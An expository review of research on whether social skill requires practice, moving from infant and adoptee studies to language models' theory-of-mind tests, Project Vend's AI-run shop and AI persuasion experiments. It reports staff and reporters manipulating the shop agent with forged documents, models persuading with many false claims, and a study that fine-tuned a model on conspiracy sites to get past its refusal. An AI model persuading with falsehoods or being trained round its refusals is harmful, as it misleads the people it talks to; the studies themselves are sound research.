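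The negotiation experiment supports this, because people who learned from experience alone did worse than those who also watched others or compared cases. A machine that held a million conversations would have the same difficulty as the therapists if nobody recorded what happened afterwards to the people it talked to.

### Infants who learn from a person but not from a screen

Infants show more directly than adults what a human can learn by watching, because adults already have decades of social experience and infants have very little.

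Babies can hear differences between speech sounds that their own language doesn't use, but they lose much of this ability towards the end of their first year. In a 2003 study by Patricia Kuhl and her colleagues, American infants regained it for Mandarin with a live speaker, but not from recordings. *The Developing Social Brain* describes three groups of nine-month-olds. A Mandarin speaker played with the first group and read to them, the second group watched films of the same speaker, and the third heard her through headphones. The training lasted 12 sessions, according to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*.

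Other evidence suggests that young children get little language from recordings. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* describes deaf parents who tried without success to teach their hearing children spoken English through television. Infants learned words from educational videos only when their parents joined in.

But babies can learn some things without company. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* also describes infants who regained the ability to tell faces of another race apart after three weeks of daily videos. Twelve-month-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home, although their parents were told not to draw attention to it. Infants also pick up statistical patterns in speech, including how often particular sounds occur, according to *Theta brain rhythms index perceptual narrowing in infant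 speech perception*.

Kuhl's result is therefore stronger evidence about how babies learn than about what recordings contain. The films and the audio contained Mandarin sounds from the same speaker, so the babies who failed had heard the sounds they needed. A live partner may have helped the other babies by keeping their attention or responding when they looked at a toy. A different kind of learner might learn well from the same recordings, as language models have from text. The experiment also concerned sounds rather than social skill. It would be a mistake to conclude from it that a machine needs a live partner too.

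### Children who missed early social contact

A severe natural experiment in Romania shows what can happen when children miss ordinary social contact early in life. Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ruled until 1989, many children entered state institutions soon after birth. They had little food and very poor hygiene, and few received personal care. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* reports that they also had few toys and that staff kept them in cots. After the regime fell, families in the United Kingdom adopted some of the children.

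*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) followed 165 Romanian adoptees and compared them with 52 children adopted within the UK who had not suffered early deprivation. The researchers assessed them at 6, 11 and 15, and again between 22 and 25. They asked parents about symptoms of autism and whether their child was too friendly with strangers, intrusive or unaware of social boundaries. They also gave IQ tests and counted a score below 80 as cognitive impairment.

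Children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the UK adoptees on most measures. The 98 who had spent longer there did much worse. This table shows how far their log odds of having each problem exceeded those of the UK adoptees, so zero would mean no difference:

| Problem | Age 6 | Age 11 | Age 15 | Ages 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate behaviour with strangers | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
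| Symptoms of autism | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| IQ below 80 | 4.4 | 5.4 | no estimate | 0.6 |

By their twenties, the more deprived group was not significantly more likely than the UK adoptees to have an IQ below 80. But their social difficulties remained, even though most had lived for about twenty years in stable and supportive families. This is further evidence against the by-product claim, because their reasoning recovered much more than their social skills did. It also shows that years of later practice don't always make up for early deprivation.

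The recovery in IQ may be less complete than it looks. A score of 80 is well below average, so someone could pass the threshold and remain impaired in smaller ways. The main improvement came after the age of 15, when the researchers also switched from an IQ test with four parts to one with two. In the more deprived group, 40% left education with no qualifications beyond the exams British pupils take at 16, compared with 19% of the UK adoptees.

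The larger problem is that these children lacked almost everything at once. Malnutrition may have harmed their brains directly, and Sonuga-Barke and colleagues had little information about their health before they entered the institutions. The researchers give good reasons to think that earlier differences between the children don't explain the results. The date of adoption depended largely on when the regime fell, and children who had spent more than six months in an institution did not differ significantly from those who had spent less in birthweight or in the genetic markers tested. This evidence supports the conclusion that deprivation did the damage, but we can't tell from it how much of the damage came from missing conversation and play rather than food.

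Early difficulties may also have left the adoptees with less practice later, as Tillmann and colleagues proposed for autistic people. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* links the adoptees' early problems to unemployment and poor friendships in early adulthood, and links those in turn to depression and anxiety. Yet 15 of the 72 more deprived adoptees who took part as adults had none of the measured problems at any age. The researchers suspect that genetic differences helped protect these 15, but don't report whether they had been better at reasoning as children.

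## What language models learn of social life from text

The Romanian adoptees were deprived of conversation, play and food together. A language model in pre-training is a cleaner case, because it receives an enormous amount of language but never interacts with anyone. If it understands people afterwards, it learned to do so from text. Researchers have mostly tested for this understanding with written questions. More recently, they have had models play games, talk to one another and run a shop.

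### False beliefs during pre-training

The standard written question is the false-belief task, in which somebody moves an object while a character is away and the person tested has to say where the character will look for it. When Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave a version to children in the early 1980s, none of the three- to four-year-olds correctly chose the old place, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

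Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 192 versions of the task to 17 models that anyone can download. They took a model's answer to be whichever of the two places it gave the higher probability as the next word. In half the versions the character sees the object move and should look in the new place, so a model that has only learned to name the old place fails them. The last sentence also varies, so that the character either "goes to get" the object or "thinks" it is somewhere.

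The researchers could track one model, OLMo 2, through its training because its developers published the training data and saved copies of the model during training. The test stories were not in the data. The version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) passed 80% on a grammar test within its first 25 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It needed at least 300 billion tokens before it stayed above chance on the belief stories. Even then its scores fluctuated, and they got worse on false beliefs. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much more text the belief stories took than grammar, from 12 to 250 times as much, but the model learned grammar much earlier by all of them.

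Text can supply part of this ability, but OLMo 2 needed far more language than a child does. A six-year-old has probably heard tens of millions of words, and OLMo 2 was trained on thousands of times more. Children can also watch people and ask them questions.

The final results depended heavily on the wording. This table shows the share of correct answers at the end of pre-training for four sizes of OLMo 2, in billions of parameters:

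| Story and last sentence | 1 | 7 | 13 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character missed the move and "goes to get" the object | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Character missed the move and "thinks" it is somewhere | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Character saw the move and "goes to get" the object | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Character saw the move and "thinks" it is somewhere | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

On the second row alone, the largest model looks better than people, who got 83% of false-belief questions right in an earlier study. On the last row, it is wrong about two times in three. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the verb "thinks" causes these errors. People who say "Alex thinks the keys are in the hall" often doubt that the keys are there, since otherwise they could say "Alex knows". A model may learn from this that "thinks" signals a false belief, and then treat true beliefs as false.

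To test the idea, Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured how a 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity differed between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of the same stories. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it read "goes to get" stories. The model did better when the character had missed the move and worse when the character had seen it, as the explanation predicts. Some of the correct answers therefore reflect a habit of speech. People show a milder form of the same bias, so this doesn't prove that the models do no reasoning about beliefs.

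*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open models by Sean Trott and colleagues, which found that larger models are more sensitive to what characters know. Larger models did better when a character's belief was false but worse when it was true.

Post-training raised overall accuracy, but unevenly. When a character had missed the move, models depended less on the word "thinks" after training to follow instructions, but more after training to reason at length. In the largest OLMo 2 model, post-training made answers about true beliefs worse. The models had most of the ability and most of the bias before any developer rewarded them for dealing well with a user. This supports the claim that models can learn some social understanding from text without practice, although what these models learned was unreliable.

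### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Results for older models are now mainly of historical interest. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 forty newly written false-belief tasks, on which it did about as well as six-year-olds. Tomer Ullman showed how easily the earlier GPT-3.5 made mistakes on such tasks. In one classic story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, but the model still often attributed the false belief to the person.

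In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues tested GPT-4 on harder stories. They collected their data in November 2023. In one story, Sarah has promised to keep Helen's surprise party secret. While Helen is visiting, Sarah spills coffee on a new dress and says she was going to wear it to Helen's party. A reader has to recognise the blunder, explain it and say how Helen felt. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on these stories and matched or exceeded people on two similar tests, but up to 42% of its answers contained hedges such as "maybe".

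Models also do well on tests of emotional intelligence. In 2025 Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five such tests to six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81%, whereas people had averaged 56%. The tests were written questions about what someone probably feels or should do, which gives an obvious advantage to a model trained on a great deal of advice about emotions. People's scores on such tests also do little to predict how well they get on with others.

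A better test is whether a model uses what it can infer. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check them. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The three questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Each has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

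| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's score of 15% is too low to be the result of guessing. It apparently judged Mary as though she knew what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would risk a bite by offering to help, and concluded that he would keep his distance and call animal control. It never considered that he could not see the snake. "Reasonable" is slightly ambiguous, since buying mouldy food turns out badly whether or not the buyer knew about the mould, but people answered the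 three questions more consistently than the models did.

The models improved when Gu and colleagues reminded them of their own answer to the first question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o improved too, but still scored only 42.2% on judgement. Telling the models to think step by step helped less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently draw the right conclusion from Mary's ignorance, but it often failed to take her ignorance into account without a reminder, which nobody would give it in a conversation. Similarly, the autistic adults who watched the puppet film answered questions about false beliefs correctly but did not anticipate what a mistaken person would do.

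GPT-5 came out almost a year after o1-preview and is stronger at mathematics, but it scored lower on both of the harder questions. This is evidence against the by-product claim, although newer models might do better.

### Games against an opponent

GPT-5 does much better when it has to outguess an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play two games against computer programs. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while the program, as the employer, chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by anticipating the employer's choice. The program also adapts to the player, so a good player considers how each choice will change the program's predictions.

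People earned an average payoff of 0.545 per round over 150 rounds, and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model earned only 0.371 and 0.359. They shirked in at least 95% of rounds, even though the program playing the employer had adapted to this. When the researchers made them predict the employer's choice before each move, and used the prediction to pick the best reply, GPT-4.1 rose to 0.556 and DeepSeek to 0.502. Only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, so DeepSeek probably gained because it stopped making the same move nearly every time.

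The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. Its results improved as the programs became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse.

Unlike answers to questions about a story, these results show that a model can act on a prediction about someone else. But Sohail and colleagues gave people three seconds for each choice in rock-paper-scissors and put no such limit on GPT-5, which also had a written record of earlier rounds. The opponents were programs that followed fixed rules and could not take offence. A game also makes it obvious that the other player's next move matters, which may be why GPT-5 used its predictions here and not in the story about Mary.

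*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested a related skill, whether models could plan and act to change what somebody else believes. The differences it reports imply that GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the false-belief tasks, people in about 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a little under half, Claude Opus 4.1 in about 36%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 34%, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku in none. All of these models except Haiku were leading models in 2025 and good at programming. If general reasoning ability were enough for this task, we would expect their scores to be closer together.

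### Conversations between models

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced SOTOPIA in 2023 to test models in open conversation, which, like most social situations, has no payoff table. Two agents each receive a description of the situation, a character to play and a goal that the other can't see. A seller might want at least £200 for a bicycle, while the buyer hopes to pay £150 and stay on good terms. The agents exchange messages until one leaves or they reach a limit, often 20 turns. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the conversation and scores each agent on seven scales. The main scale, from 0 to 10, measures how far the agent achieved its goal. Others cover the relationship between the characters, what the agent learned and whether it behaved believably.

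Both agents in SOTOPIA normally say clearly what they mean. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Veil*, made one of them harder to talk to. A vague partner says things like "It might work, you know what I mean." An indirect partner says "We'll think about it" and means no. An upset partner expresses so much feeling that the facts get lost. Each kind of partner appeared in 180 conversations, as did an ordinary one. These are the average scores of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, when it talked to each:

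| Partner | Goal (0 to 10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) | Mutual understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.60 | 3.41 | 4.56 |
| Vague | 5.61 | 1.91 | 1.76 |
| Indirect | 5.35 | 1.95 | 2.41 |
| Upset | 5.25 | 1.61 | 2.03 |

Three other small models showed the same pattern. Agents' success at reaching their goals fell less than their understanding did, so an agent could often get some of what it wanted from a partner it had failed to understand.

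The test itself causes some of this loss, because difficult partners are instructed partly to block understanding, for example by refusing to confirm anything. Even a tactful person might make little progress with such a partner, and the researchers did not have people take the models' place for comparison. Three of the models that the paper calls "frontier" have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest current models might cope better.

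When Xuan and colleagues told two of the models to ask clarifying questions and check what the partner meant, the models' scores hardly changed. Training them to imitate successful conversations by the larger GPT-4o, and then the best of their own conversations with difficult partners, helped a little more. With a vague partner, one model's score for mutual understanding rose from 1.91 to 2.15, still well below the 4.45 it had scored with an ordinary partner before any training. As with the clinicians who read a manual, instructions improved conduct less than attempts with feedback did, though neither helped much here.

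*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from simulated practice. The learner, a model with 4 billion parameters, held conversations with a copy of itself. For each of the learner's messages, a larger model wrote two alternatives. One said the same thing more briefly, and the other could change the strategy, for example by accepting a limit the copy had mentioned. The copy then replied once to each version. A formula picked the alternative that seemed to make the most progress towards the learner's goal relative to its length, and the learner was trained to write more like it.

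After training, the average goal score on SOTOPIA rose from 4.33 to 5.61, and the relationship score from −0.19 to 0.82. Asking the untrained model to be concise had already raised the goal score to 4.69. The trained model also did better on a second set of simulated conversations, so it had learned more than how to do well on one test.

This is practice, but with a language model as the partner. A language model may respond better than a person would to a clumsy message, or accept an argument that would annoy a person. So a model can become very good at dealing with copies of itself without becoming better at dealing with people.

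The judge is a second weakness. In the study by Xuan's team, a GPT-4o judge gave a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family a goal score of 7.73 with an ordinary partner. In the study by Gong and colleagues, a DeepSeek judge gave a newer Qwen model of the same size 4.33 before training. The partners and the choice of scenarios also differed, so the judges may not explain the whole gap, but the scores clearly don't measure social skill on a fixed scale. Xuan's team compared its judge with human raters and found correlations of about 0.8 for confusion and mutual understanding. But human raters who read a transcript still have to guess how the people in it would have felt, and only a test with real buyers can show whether they would deal with the same seller again.

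### Behaviour without words

Written tests leave out gaze, gesture and timing. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow these in video. Its benchmark, NEST, has 14,024 questions about 1,208 clips of young children, mostly with adults, each about 12 seconds long. In a typical clip, a child points across a dinner table at a cup and her mother reaches for it. The models tested had learned from images as well as text, so they had more information to draw on than a model trained only on text.

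The best model on the public clips was the open Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters:

| Question | People | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting, activity and the child's age | 82.1% | 88.5% |
| Whether two people are attending to the same thing | 93.2% | 62.0% |
| What happens at a given moment | 95.3% | 67.3% |
| What caused a reaction | 86.1% | 76.7% |
| What an action led to | 94.0% | 58.3% |
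| All questions | 87.5% | 76.0% |

The model was better than people at describing the scene but much worse at following how the people in it interacted. Its weakness at identifying what an action led to is informative because effects are harder than causes to guess from general knowledge. If a child reaches for a toy, somebody probably offered it, but children respond to offers in different ways, so the model has to see what the child did. Across the models, the typical score on questions about a given moment was about 44% when the action lasted less than a second and about 60% when it lasted five seconds or more. Many of the signs that a speaker should stop or change the subject are brief.

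More training helped with some of this. When Huynh and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a few hundred other clips, the share of relevant details in its descriptions rose from 11% to 23%. It now wrote "reaches for the bag, lifts it, and looks inside" where it had previously written "interacting". The same training did not help the 27-billion-parameter model, which already scored about 24%. Part of the gap therefore comes from vocabulary, but the larger model's errors about gaze and timing probably don't. A small program built only to detect gaze was slightly better than any of the general models at telling whether two people were attending to the same thing.

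The study is a limited guide to current systems. The only commercial models it tested, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, were small, and they scored 73.4% and 69.7% overall. Toddlers are also an unusual subject, and models may have seen far more video of adults talking.

### A shop run by a language model

In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with the company Andon Labs in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack.

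According to Anthropic, staff talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving some goods away, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to the discounts, but was offering them again within days. Like the models that correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mould, it could give the right answer when asked but did not use it.

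Poor social understanding is only one possible explanation. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, Claudius may have understood that customers were seeing what they could get, and agreed anyway. The staff who were its customers were also unusually hard to serve, because many of them enjoyed testing it, and no human shopkeeper served them for comparison.

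The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. The company used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave Claudius better records of its costs and customers, and added a second model as chief executive. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. The chief executive was a weak check, since it approved far more requests for leniency than it refused. Anthropic gave more credit to rules that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A shop assistant following such a rule can resist a customer's flattery without recognising it, so the shop's better finances are only weak evidence of better social skill.

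Staff could still mislead Claudius. They persuaded it that an employee had been elected the shop's chief executive, and it was ready to agree to a contract for future deliveries of onions until someone pointed out that American law forbids such contracts. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who had a version of the shop in their newsroom, talked it into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. When Andon Labs added a chief executive there too, the reporters used forged documents to persuade the models that the board had suspended the new chief executive.

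## Experiments on persuasion by AI systems

A contributor to the forum LessWrong has predicted that even very advanced language models will have poor social skills, because they get almost no practice at changing people's minds. The contributor thinks neither pre-training nor post-training teaches this skill. To teach it, a developer would have to hire a great many people for the model to practise on, which the contributor expects to be very expensive, or find a cheaper substitute, such as other AI systems. The contributor allows that the prediction could be wrong. General intelligence might bring social skill without much practice, or a model might persuade people without much social skill, for example because it knows more than they do.

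### Debaters and canvassers against AI models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a human persuader or a model, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something other than politics, and the researchers counted only the shift in opinion beyond the control group's.

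Some of the human persuaders were 132 ordinary crowd workers. Another 87 were the best performers in a tournament that 1,154 crowd workers had entered. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in the job. This table gives the results in percentage points:

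| Persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the ten issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of study. They competed for a £1,000 prize for the best performer.

The canvassers' experience seems to have helped them only a little. They shifted opinion 2.2 points further than ordinary crowd workers, and about as far as the best amateurs. But most of their earlier conversations were presumably in person and about donations, so they may still have learned something from those 10,000 conversations. The debaters' practice for the experiment was also of limited use. Each held about five trial conversations, but nobody told them how persuasive they had been. Therapists who don't improve with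 experience may also lack feedback on how well they did.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters that feedback. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they shifted opinion by 1.0 point more than before, which could easily be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The models' lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only the models in the same experiment.) Eight hours is short compared with the nine years the average debater had spent in competitions, so this is weak evidence against practice with feedback, but it suggests that skilled people can't quickly catch up by studying how the models argue.

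The fourth experiment tested the canvassers at fundraising, which is their job. Their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. (This gap of 14.7 pence comes from the latest version of the paper. In June, Clark reported a gap of 10.8 pence in *Import AI 462*, based on an earlier version.) The result matters because participants were giving away real money, although the amount was small.

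Most of the effect on opinion faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might produce a more lasting change, but these experiments didn't test that.

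The setting also favoured the models in some ways. Participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a typed conversation with a stranger. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than their persuaders, and that a friend or a family doctor has the advantage of a relationship. None of the persuaders had the authority and trust that Patel considers the main source of power. Canvassers may also lose more of their persuasiveness than a model does when nobody can see or hear them, though the researchers cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

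### Why the models won

The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out how much speed and length mattered, the researchers made some of the models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write replies about as long as the debaters'.

Models don't reliably write to a set length, so the researchers adjusted their instructions every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is a model's average so far and *p* is the share of its conversations already complete, the next target is

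(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If the researchers wanted an average of 51 words and a model had averaged 61 over the first half of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words. This method matched the average length but not the length of each message.

The slowed models did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' usual lead to the number of checkable claims they make. The models made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion shifted.

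The participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers slowed the models, participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well the model understood them fell by only about 7. The models therefore seem to have beaten the experts mainly by supplying more information, rather than by understanding people better. The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

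Knowing more is only part of the advantage, because many of the claims were false. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Checking facts before typing them therefore slows a debater down without making her much more persuasive.

The number of claims doesn't explain everything, however. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's average conversation, an increase of 54%, so the coached debaters made roughly 4.6. The slowed models made 12 and shifted opinion no further. Hackenburg and colleagues assume that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims. At full speed, the models gained 4.2 points by going from 12 claims to 37. At the same rate, going from 4.6 claims to 12 should have been worth about

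4.2 × ln(12/4.6) / ln(37/12) ≈ 3.6 points.

The slowed models should therefore have clearly beaten the debaters, but they only tied. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or responded to what the participant had said. The researchers' own comparison of people and models at equal numbers of claims also favors people, by 1.4 points, but this difference could be chance and disappears without the slowed models.

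Even so, the slowed models matched some of the best debaters in the world, which faster typing can't explain. They may have compensated for a weaker sense of their audience with a better memory for facts, which helps a great deal in typed arguments about policy but would help less in consoling a friend.

### Persuading someone whose wishes are unknown

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested more directly whether a model needs to read people to persuade them. In their game, a persuader must convince another player to choose one of three proposals. The persuader has all the information about the proposals, while the other player has only some of it and may want different things.

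Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the other player, who values safety and fast development, prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if he also reveals the advantages of B, she will choose B. Telling her everything therefore fails, so he has to find out what she knows and wants before deciding what to say. In an easier version of the game, he can see this information on the screen.

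In the first experiment, the other player was a program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and that responded only to relevant facts. In the second, people played the same role with wishes that the researchers gave them. In the third, people followed their own wishes. The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The table shows how often each kind of persuader succeeded:

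| Other player | Knowledge and wishes | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Visible | 22% | 65% |
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Person playing a role | Visible | 35% | 66% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with own wishes | Visible | 54% | 94% |
| Person with own wishes | Hidden | 37% | 43% |

Against the program with hidden wishes, o3 did no better than a persuader who revealed facts at random. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). Against people playing a role, it asked hardly any questions but still won about half the games. When those people's wishes were hidden, it did at least as well as human persuaders, although its small leads could be due to chance.

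People were easier to persuade than the program partly because they cooperated. They sometimes said what they wanted without being asked. When two proposals seemed equally good to them, they could accept the persuader's choice, whereas the program always kept its first preference. They almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information, so poor reasoning alone does not explain o3's success.

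This is good evidence that a model can persuade cooperative people without first working out what they want. A guarded person, such as an employer who hides how much he would pay, behaves more like the program, and persuading him may require the skill that o3 lacked. But the experiments with people were small. Moore and colleagues had to discard more than half the games, mostly because the other player's first choice didn't match the recorded wishes, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. They also caution that o3 may have failed against the program because it planned poorly over several steps, not because it misunderstood minds. Newer models may have overcome this weakness, since GPT-5 did better than people in a similar test of planning to change what somebody believes.

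### What makes a model more persuasive

If social skill came automatically with intelligence, more capable models should be much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether capability and other factors made models more persuasive. Their three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their opinions before and after a typed conversation with a model. These conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the exchange itself added to the models' persuasiveness.

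The table shows how much each change added to the shift in opinion:

| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.50 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model details about the person | 0.43 |
| Training open models to copy successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
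| Choosing open models' replies with a reward model | 2.32 |
| Choosing frontier models' replies with a reward model | 0.63 |

Training compute is the amount of calculation used in pre-training, and models with more of it are usually more capable in general. By this estimate, a model with a hundred times the compute would gain only about 3.2 points in persuasion. The researchers found no reliable link between compute and persuasion among models that companies had trained further in their own ways. A newer version of GPT-4o gained more than 3.2 points from changes OpenAI made after pre-training, which the company has not fully disclosed. General ability therefore seems to help, but later training can help more. This counts against the by-product claim, though compute is only a rough measure of reasoning ability.

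The researchers also told the models to use various methods of persuasion, of which presenting facts and evidence worked best. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the other person's views before offering any argument, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Human canvassers have shifted attitudes with long, attentive conversations, so the models may be bad at the method, or it may depend on hearing and seeing the persuader. Giving the models details about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for the original opinion, added less than half a point on average. Either the models used these details poorly or the details are of little help in a short argument about policy.

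### Copying successes and learning from results

The same experiments are one of the best available tests of whether feedback teaches a model something that imitation doesn't. The researchers used two of Meta's open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. They first trained some copies to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this didn't reliably make the copies more persuasive.

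The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would shift. Before each reply, the Llama model drafted at least 12 messages, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted shift. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of an unmodified GPT-4o from 2024. The reward model could make these predictions because it had learned from the results of conversations, including failures.

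Imitation may have failed because persuasive conversations are not always skilful. If a participant was already wavering, even a dull argument might have changed her opinion a lot, and a model that copied the argument would learn little of use. Successful conversations also contain few examples of what to do after an argument fails, and one early mistake can lead an imitator to make others.

However, the systems differed in more than whether they learned from imitation or feedback. The reward model was trained on about six times as many conversations as the imitation models. It was also far more capable than the smaller Llama, so it might have picked good messages even without training on results. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to let GPT-4o choose among the same drafts without that training. Drafting 12 replies and keeping the best is also an advantage, whatever the reward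 model has learned.

The reward model seems to have done more than favour longer lists of facts. Its choices added 1.15 checkable claims to a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared different instructions, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. At that rate, which may not apply here, the added claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The gap suggests that the reward model also learned which arguments work or when to use them, which is closer to what people mean by social skill.

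Frontier models gained much less from the same treatment. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts are more alike, so the reward model has less to choose from. The developers' own post-training may also have already taught the models much of what the reward model had learned.

A later study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), found the opposite pattern. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and had 835 Americans read its texts on ten political questions. The first stage used conspiracy websites, because the model otherwise refused to write persuasively. The second trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, which raised its effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations. The third used pairs of arguments on the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other. This added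 only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

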